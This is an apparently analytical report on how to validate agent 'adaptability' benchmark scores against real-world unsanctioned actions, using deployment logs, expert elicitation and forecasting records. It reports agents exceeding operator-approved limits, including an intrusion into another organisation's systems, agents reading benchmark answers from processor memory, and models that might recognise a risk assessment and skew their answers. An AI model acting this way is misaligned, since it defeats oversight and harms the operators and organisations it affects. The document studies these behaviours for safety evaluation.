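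People also affect how long an agent runs. Newer users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements account for much of the increase. Adaptability scores would change with each model release. If newer models scored higher, a researcher could find a strong correlation between scores and turn length over those months simply because both were rising.

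Anthropic's figures on its own staff's use of Claude Code are closer to what a validation study needs. From August to December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better recovery from obstacles could have contributed to both changes. But the staff were also gaining experience with the tool, and interventions were counted per session, not per obstacle, so a session with fewer obstacles would have fewer interventions even if the agent had not improved.

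Fewer interventions can also mean that people are paying less attention. OpenAI's researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once, which leaves less time to watch each one. More experienced Claude Code users, however, interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. This is probably because they had stopped approving each step and stepped in only when something went wrong.

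Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has an even chance of completing a software task that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasts about 42 minutes, but Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent works. An agent that did five hours of human work in 20 minutes would score five hours on METR's measure but have a 20-minute turn. METR's tests also involve no human interaction or real consequences. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less independence than the models can handle. That may well be true, but the difference between five hours and 42 minutes is weak evidence for it.

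To cover a wider range of uses, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which customers use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Many of the riskiest groups of actions, such as apparent theft of access keys, were probably security tests. The data include failed steps and later successes, but Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. Recovery therefore can't be measured from these data, because that requires whole sessions in which each success can be matched to the failure it followed.

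### Recovery and the user's expertise

The study of 400,000 sessions has the closest published measure of recovery. Anthropic counts a session as having hit trouble if it shows clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or an annoyed user, and then measures how many of these sessions still succeeded. "Verified success" requires a favourable judgement by the classifier and at least one solid sign of success, such as passing tests or saved code that matches the task.

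When sessions ran into trouble, those with users the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. When partial success also counts, the rates were 60% for novices and about 80% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices' troubled sessions failed with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and estimated value, so easier tasks probably don't explain most of the difference.

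These rates depend on the user as well as the agent. If one model's users are mainly experts and another's are mainly novices, the first may recover nearly four times as often even though the models are equally adaptable. Anyone validating the scores would have to match users by expertise and count only recoveries that happen before the user's next message. They would also need a narrower definition of trouble, because an agent's own typing mistake can cause an error when there is no obstacle. Verified success also doesn't show how the agent achieved the result.

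### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

The most developed comparison of agents' test scores with their actual use concerns task horizon rather than adaptability. It is still a useful precedent because both scores are supposed to reflect how well an agent performs without help.

For its September post, OpenAI had an automatic classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks that its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. METR's tests allow none, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. For example, if 60% of such tasks succeeded and 55% of those successes involved help, only 27% of the tasks succeeded without help. Some of the tasks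 that involved help might also have succeeded without it, since not every intervention is necessary.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make the reported success rates too high or too low. If 500 of 1,000 tasks succeeded, 200 failed and 300 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. One of OpenAI's charts also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which could remove the longest and rarest tasks.

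Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company data of this kind contradict the benchmarks. By his account, OpenAI published an update in November with a revised method and a longer series, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart covering a single period alongside its Gemini Argon model. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. The horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

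These ratios are based on different benchmark horizons, 8.8 hours (16 minutes times 33) and about 6.2 hours (nine minutes times 41). Naam estimates horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score combining many benchmarks, rather than using direct measurements by METR. His rule of thumb is that five points on the index double the 80% horizon, so different horizons are reasonable if the two companies' models have different index scores. Both figures exceed the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart, which is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. By his rule, a model with an 8.8-hour horizon would score nearly six points higher on the index than Mythos Preview, and one with a 6.2-hour horizon would score about three points higher.

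| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success in company data | 16 minutes, adjusted | 9 minutes |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark horizon that the ratio implies | 8.8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio if the benchmark horizon were four hours | 15 | 27 |
| Naam's ratio after a tenfold allowance for expertise | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The four-hour row uses an older model from a third company, so it only shows how much the ratios depend on the extrapolation.

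The last row reflects a reply that Naam himself discusses. METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that. AI researchers know their own code well, so a job that takes one of them 16 minutes might take METR's programmers over two hours. A tenfold difference is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take. The difference in expertise could therefore explain most of the gap or much less of it.

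Ambiguous requests could also lower success rates in the company data, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a checkable answer. Naam adjusted the OpenAI data for this and finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He describes no such adjustment for Google, so the nine-minute and 16-minute figures are not quite comparable. It is debatable whether researchers should remove ambiguous tasks, because working out what a vague request means is part of the job. An agent that can't do it will be less useful, and perhaps less dangerous, than its benchmark scores suggest.

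The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. In a benchmark, every model gets the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer work. If they also give better agents the harder 15-minute tasks and do the easy ones themselves, the success rate on 15-minute tasks could stay flat while the agents improve.

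Mistakes in estimating task length could make the 80% horizon look too short. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of ten-minute tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks. If a third of the tasks in the ten-minute group would really take four hours, its measured success rate there is about 77%, so its 80% horizon appears to be under ten minutes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that METR compared Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. But even estimates that correlate well with actual completion times could put many tasks in the wrong group.

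Naam makes a good case that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean several hours of reliable work inside a company. The benchmark could still predict which agents do better. If every model's horizon in actual use were one thirty-third of its benchmark horizon, the benchmark would rank the models perfectly, and dividing by 33 would correct its figures. The gap is a bigger problem if it is growing, because a benchmark could then rank the models correctly but greatly exaggerate how much better the newest one is. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

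Neither Google's nor OpenAI's data can show whether adaptability scores predict dangerous autonomy. To test a ranking, researchers need several models doing comparable work in the same period. Google's chart covers one period, and OpenAI's monthly series mixes changes in the models with changes in what people asked of them. Both also measure success at ordinary tasks, so even a close match with benchmark scores would not show that the scores predict unsanctioned actions.

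### Automatic and full grading

Benchmarks may also overstate success because they grade only what a computer can check. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic and full grading on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its code with the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not seen. The code passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

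METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, as a maintainer would before accepting a contribution, and found none acceptable without changes. Four had passed the automatic tests, but none of these four included adequate tests, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

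The sample is too small to show that the true rate of acceptable solutions is close to zero. None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but the 95% interval still extends to about 22%, and for the four that passed the tests it extends to 60%. Both projects have high standards, the agent had only basic tools, and METR's staff, not the maintainers, estimated the repair times. METR also dropped runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, which affects scores in the same way as the treatment of forbidden workarounds. The model is old, so the 38% is weak evidence about current agents, but it would still be worth comparing the same two ways of grading on newer ones.

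The stricter grading may be less relevant to dangerous autonomy. A program that steals a password works just as well without documentation or an approved coding style. Of the four solutions that passed the tests, only one had a fault in its core function. An automatic test that overstates an agent's usefulness to a software team could therefore measure its ability to do damage fairly accurately. Full grading would matter more for harm that depends on persuading a careful reviewer, as in the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests.

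### Access for outsiders

Most deployment logs belong to the companies whose agents a study would assess. Anthropic gave outside researchers indirect access to its logs in 2026, when METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic shared the totals but not the transcripts. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish findings it didn't welcome.

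Researchers could test adaptability scores with a sample like METR's, which consisted of Claude Code conversations from a period spanning the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. Users and their tasks probably change less over a few weeks than over a year. If the new model had a higher adaptability score, researchers could check whether agents recovered without help and took unsanctioned routes more often after the switch. They would have to repeat the test for several releases, because one release provides only one comparison and users may try harder tasks when they get a new model.

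The privacy rules would make rare events hard to study. Anthropic drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. Ten borrowed logins in 250,000 conversations might disappear from the results. The sample also included only individual subscribers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It excluded business and API customers, whose stricter permissions may create more obstacles.

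Outside researchers also had trouble checking their questions. They could not read the conversations, so they tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Public transcripts of coding agents, such as the SWE-chat collection, would be a closer match for an adaptability study, though corporate systems may still have different restrictions and obstacles.

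METR had much deeper access for a study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff (Infobae, 2026). It estimated that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

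ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR's access was still worthwhile because it could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which outsiders with only the public version could not do. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

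Redactions don't have to be that extensive. In its review of four companies in February and March, METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. A study of adaptability scores could also reveal much less about how developers build their models. The developer could keep the transcripts and training details secret if it agreed in advance to publish each model's six counts and the classifier's error rates. Companies might still object on commercial grounds, since a table of unsanctioned actions could embarrass the one with the highest rate.

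Even a developer's own monitoring can be incomplete. According to CNA, METR estimates that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

Companies that use agents can also collect logs themselves. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by a software vendor, combines Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records. It classifies agents partly by turn length, which has the weaknesses already described, but companies that kept full transcripts could instead label the obstacles agents met and the routes they took. They could also compare agents from several developers on similar work under the same permissions, which no developer can do with its own logs alone. This comparison would not depend on developers' willingness to disclose their agents' misconduct.

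## Using expert estimates and forecasting records

The most serious harms have not happened yet, so logs and incident records do not include them. To estimate how likely such a harm is for an agent with a given adaptability score, researchers have to ask experts. Their estimates may be the best information a developer or regulator has, but they do not validate the score. If an expert thinks that an agent scoring 80% is twice as dangerous as one scoring 40%, that is a belief about the score, and it could be wrong.

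Forecasts can validate a score once the outcomes are known. Two similar groups could predict what a set of agents will do over the next six months, with only one group seeing the adaptability scores. If the group with the scores is reliably more accurate, the scores contain useful information about behaviour outside the test, even if the forecasters can't explain why.

### From a score to a probability

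The best-developed method for turning test results into risk estimates comes from research on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, adapts the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in several rounds and learn each other's reasons in between. For an adaptability score, the steps would be:

1. Define the scenario in detail. For example, a coding agent at a mid-sized company has access to internal files and meets a refused login during routine work.
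2. Split the scenario into stages. The agent tries a forbidden route, the attempt succeeds, and nobody stops it before someone suffers a loss. Experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
3. Ask for probabilities at about five score levels. One question might be, "If an agent overcomes 60% of the unexpected obstacles in this test, how likely is a forbidden attempt to succeed?" Experts give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
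4. Let the experts discuss their answers, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree.
5. Ask every question again.
6. Combine the second set of answers.

In the last step, researchers can easily get the total risk wrong by averaging the experts' estimates for each stage before multiplying. Suppose one expert gives 20% for each of two stages and another gives 80% for each. The first believes the whole sequence has a 4% chance and the second 64%, which averages to 34%. Averaging each stage first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. SaferAI avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together when it calculates the total risk.

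Splitting a scenario into stages can also multiply errors. If experts overestimate the probability of each of four stages by a quarter, their combined estimate will be about 2.4 times too high. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspects that showing experts what a model can do and asking them directly about the outcome would work better. That might well be more accurate for a single forecast, but stages let researchers see where experts disagree and replace some guesses with data. For instance, they could use deployment logs to measure how often agents meet obstacles.

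### Two panels on cyber risk

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried an early version of the method in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They chose five of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, with fastest human solving times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each challenge, experts imagined a language model that could solve it but nothing harder. They estimated the chance that a cybercrime group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The researchers told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%.

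Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, two of those could not attend, and two left halfway through the two-hour workshop. The researchers also excluded answers from two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups, and these are their final estimates as published:

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
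| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Only five people gave an estimate for the hardest task, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their average is 58%, and every individual estimate differs from it by at least 12 points. Reporting only the average would hide the disagreement.

Discussion seems to have increased the difference between the groups' estimates. On the four-hour task, Group A's average rose from 52% to 58% after the experts talked, while Group B's stayed at about 33%. Members of each group may have persuaded one another, in which case their estimates were not independent, and dividing the same people differently might have produced different numbers.

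The groups' reasons are more relevant to adaptability scores than their numbers. Group A thought that a model able to solve hard challenges would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that solving isolated challenges is weak evidence of the ability to develop real malware, which involves many interconnected problems. The groups disagreed about whether the test predicts real-world ability. Experts who estimate harm from an adaptability score would have to make the same judgement, which a validation study is supposed to test.

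Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine larger risk models, covering attacks from phishing to espionage. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. This low rate is probably typical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that people who understand both a risk domain and AI development are especially scarce. The work is also slow, since a single risk model can require each expert to make 50 estimates, each of them twice.

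The nine experts worked on only one model, of a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Their estimates of probabilities varied less than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was one third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

To scale up the estimation, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than Claude's. The researchers recommend against using the exact figures for decisions. All nine risk models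 concern human criminals who use AI, so the figures don't directly measure the risk from agents that exceed their authority on their own.

Experts disagree even more about extreme outcomes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' estimates of this risk with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates clustered around 10%, with a standard deviation one-fifth of the researchers'. A panel of simulated experts would therefore greatly understate the researchers' uncertainty.

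MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are not tied to any test score, so even a panel this large can't show how risk changes as agents become more adaptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about future capabilities, propensities and deployment. An adaptability score mainly provides evidence about capabilities.

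### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Researchers can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the researchers know but the experts don't. If an expert gives ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, about nine in ten should do so. The ranges should also be narrow, because a very wide range is likely to contain the answer even if the expert knows little about the question. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces formal performance weighting to Cooke's work in 1991 and describes such protocols as standard in high-stakes fields.

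Suppose one expert's ranges contain the truth nine times in ten and another's only four times in ten. The first puts the chance of a harm at 10% and the second at 40%. A simple average is 25%, but giving the first expert three times the weight lowers the combined estimate to 17.5%.

Experts' accuracy on questions with known answers is useful here only if it carries over to the question whose answer is unknown. An expert may know a great deal about past ransomware payments and very little about what an agent does when it can't complete its task by any permitted means. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit extreme risks poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

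The best available check comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so giving them more weight would have changed the group's estimates little. They may still be better at judging long-term risks, but nobody will know for decades.

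Researchers could better weight experts' estimates by testing the experts on questions closer to dangerous autonomy. Before a laboratory publishes the results of a contained test of unsanctioned actions, researchers could ask experts to predict how often each agent took such actions, then give more weight to the experts who predicted most accurately. That accuracy might still not carry over to forecasts of a catastrophe, but it would do so more plausibly than accuracy about benchmarks or ransomware.

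### Comparing forecasts with and without the score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On some other scales, higher scores are better. Epoch AI explains that on the forecasting leaderboard ForecastBench, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

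Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent will take at least five unsanctioned actions in its next 1,000 logged runs. After seeing a high adaptability score, she raises this to 40%. Her Brier score on the question improves from 0.49 to 0.36 if the agent takes that many, and worsens from 0.09 to 0.16 if it doesn't. A single question cannot show whether seeing the adaptability score helped her, because a sensible revision sometimes makes a forecast worse.

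Suppose there are 50 questions. Forecasters who know only each agent's general capability average 0.20, and those who also see the adaptability score average 0.17. This 15% improvement would be direct evidence of incremental validity if it were reliable, which depends on how much the gain varies from question to question. If the standard deviation of the gain is 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/√50, or about 0.021, and the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so the adaptability score might have added nothing. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval would run from about 0.002 to 0.058, which only just excludes zero.

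These intervals assume 50 independent questions. If there are five questions about each of ten agents, one misleading adaptability score could make five forecasts wrong, and the intervals would be too narrow.

Small differences in Brier scores can also depend on how researchers process the forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that language models can match the best human forecasters, discusses one comparison on 177 questions. The model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after the researchers statistically adjusted the model's probabilities. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The questions had also resolved before the test, so information about the answers could have leaked into the forecasts. Researchers testing an adaptability score should therefore collect forecasts before the outcomes occur and decide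 on any adjustments in advance.

The Brier score is a poor guide to forecasting skill when events are very rare. Suppose half of a group of agents each have a 0.2% chance of causing an incident and the other half each have a 1.8% chance. A forecaster who says 1% for every agent expects a Brier score of 0.0099. One who knows the exact risks expects about 0.0098, even though she can tell which agents are nine times as likely to cause an incident. Detecting that difference would take very many questions. Questions about common events are much more informative, as are questions about thresholds that about half the agents will cross.

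The whole comparison could follow a test that Alan Chan proposes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. A developer or regulator would show people a model's results on some tests and ask them to predict its results on others. The forecasters must not be able to run the new tests themselves, and a judge would compare their predictions with what the model does. If developers predict little better than chance, a regulator has reason to be cautious about their safety claims.

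Chan also suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. To test incremental validity, the control group should also know the agent's general capability. Researchers could show each forecaster the scores for a randomly chosen half of the agents, so that differences in forecasting skill would largely cancel out.

Chan's proposal tests predictions about the results of other tests, so researchers would have to replace those results with outcomes from actual use. He also points out that running more tests might be simpler than asking for predictions, and that people may be so bad at predicting test results that researchers learn little from individual comparisons. The first objection is weaker for real-world behaviour, because more tests cannot show whether tests predict it. The second could still apply. If neither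 group can predict what agents do, a useful score might look useless because the forecasters did not know how to use it. Researchers can check this by also fitting a simple statistical model that predicts outcomes from the scores.

### What the resolved forecasts show

Most AI forecasts that have resolved so far concern benchmarks, and forecasters' record on these is mixed. In one tournament, 38 of 172 questions had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute analyzed the results, and participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI achieved it that month. If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, their Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

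Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend. A study of adaptability scores should compare forecasters with similar rules. If forecasters who see the scores cannot beat the prediction that each new agent will behave like its predecessor, the scores have little practical value, even if they make the forecasts somewhat more accurate.

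The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than it looked.

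Another group did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses predictions by 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI and many worried about its risks:

| Question for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench | 62% | 82% |
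| Best score on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level to medium? | 60% chance | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high? | 30% chance | Yes |
| Will OpenAI raise its model autonomy risk level to medium? | 65% chance | Yes |
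| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results except for Cybench and, to a lesser degree, OSWorld. The three forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters were bad at judging risk, but they show that people who forecast benchmark results accurately may not do as well on other questions. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

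The autonomy question resolved according to OpenAI's own classification of what its models could do, and companies base such classifications largely on tests. A forecaster who used an adaptability score to predict the autonomy level would mostly be predicting one set of test results from another, even though this question sounds closest to dangerous autonomy.

New evidence can make a forecast outdated long before it resolves. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest task horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her January forecast was much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours, if anyone could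 still measure it.

She was right to revise her forecast, but her revision did not resolve the question. Researchers comparing two groups should score forecasts made on the same date, because otherwise the group that updates later has an unfair advantage. Her doubt about measurement was also justified, because METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that a forecast of 24 hours could have been far too high or far too low.

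### Forecasting incidents

A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can predict incidents. Past scores usually form a trend that forecasters can extend, while incidents also depend on permissions, safeguards and what people ask agents to do. None of the resolved questions described above was about how often agents take unsanctioned actions.

Surveys about harm exist, but the outcomes they forecast lie far in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, so even this milder harm probably won't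 provide a test soon.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people alive. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Asking for the risk in each scenario resembles asking for it at several adaptability scores, but the scenarios would differ in far more than adaptability, so the fivefold difference can't be attributed to adaptability.

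The events of 2026 could have resolved much shorter-term questions. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that leading developers disclosed a series of events between May and September in which their agents exceeded the limits operators had approved. If forecasters had been asked in May whether any developer would disclose an agent's intrusion into another organisation's systems by October, the question would have resolved "yes".

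But such a question cannot test an adaptability score, because it has one answer for the whole industry, and forecasters need questions about particular agents with different scores. The answer also depends on what companies disclose, so a forecaster could do well by knowing which companies are candid. A better question would be whether independent reviewers will find at least five unsanctioned actions in a random sample of 1,000 runs of a named agent under stated permissions. Researchers would need access to the agents' logs, which would limit how many such questions they could ask.

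Small details in a forecasting question's wording can decide its answer. The June survey also asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already public. A question about agents could fail in the same way over details such as whether an attempt that the system refused counts as an action. The coding rules described earlier would settle many such disputes in advance, if the forecasters see them too.

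### When experts already know the scores

Suppose experts rate the danger of 20 agents after seeing the agents' adaptability scores, and the ratings correlate with the scores at 0.9. The experts may have based their ratings on the scores, so the correlation could reflect their trust in the test rather than the test's ability to predict danger.

Murray and colleagues built this feature into their malware study by asking participants what would follow if a model could solve a given task. Some participants also said they felt pushed to raise their estimates because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty. In the later ransomware study, human estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, while those based on Claude's answers sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the human experts' answers may have risen because they saw all the tasks together. The estimates can still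 be useful for planning, but researchers cannot cite the rising pattern as evidence that the benchmark measures danger.

To keep the adaptability scores from influencing experts, researchers could ask them to estimate each agent's risk from descriptions of its behaviour in ordinary use, without its name or test results, and then compare the estimates with the scores. This is hard to do because leading models' results are public and an expert may recognise a model from its behaviour. An expert who doesn't recognise the model may still rate it as dangerous because it seems generally capable, so researchers would have to control for general capability. Even then, the comparison would show only how well the scores agree with expert opinion.

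Researchers can also measure how much experts rely on the scores. They could give some experts the true scores and others the same scores assigned to the wrong agents, then reveal the swap afterwards and discard the misled estimates. If the estimates followed the false scores as closely as the true ones, the experts were probably ignoring the other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a small test of this kind by SaferAI, which sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review. SaferAI had falsified three of them, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, who may have found errors in his own field easier to spot than errors in an unfamiliar score.

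Using language models as simulated experts makes the problem worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls it "epistemic circularity" when language models estimate the risks of systems built the same way they are. The benchmark results may also be in the models' training data, so withholding the scores from the prompt might not stop them from affecting the estimates. More capable models could also recognise that they are in a risk assessment and bias their answers.

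The workshop's suggestion of checking parts of a risk model separately is more promising. Experts could estimate how often agents at each score level would succeed at a forbidden action, and researchers could then have agents attempt it in a contained copy of a company's systems. If experts predicted 30% at one level and 60% at another but agents succeeded about half the time at both, the experts would be wrong about the link between score and success at that stage. The test would not show how often agents attempt such actions in actual use, but it would replace one of the experts' assumptions with a measured success rate.

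The comparison of resolved forecasts largely avoids circularity, because the outcome does not depend on what the forecasters believed. But developers can change the outcome by acting on the scores. For example, a company might see a high score and remove the agent's access to passwords. If the agent then takes few unsanctioned actions, forecasters who trusted the score will look wrong, even though the score may have been an accurate warning. Researchers should therefore ask for forecasts under stated permissions and safeguards, and exclude any question where these change before it resolves.

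## Designing the study and working out how much data it needs

A full validation study scores each agent for adaptability, tracks it in actual use, and compares its rate of unsanctioned actions with those of other agents. Medical researchers and personnel psychologists have used most of these steps for decades. Getting enough data is the hard part, because there are few leading models and serious incidents are rare.

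### From a frozen test to a final comparison

Researchers first fix the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing power, and the treatment of forbidden workarounds. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that testers specify software versions, clear leftover files between tasks, keep the answers where agents can't reach them, and avoid live websites that may change. It also recommends trying to write an automatic solver to show that the tasks can be completed. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, failed to protect its answers, leaving them in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.

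Some faults will appear only after the freeze. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one of METR's test suites that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. If researchers keep the full logs, they can correct such a bug and rescore every model the same way. Rescoring only the models whose scores look wrong would let the researchers' expectations influence the data.

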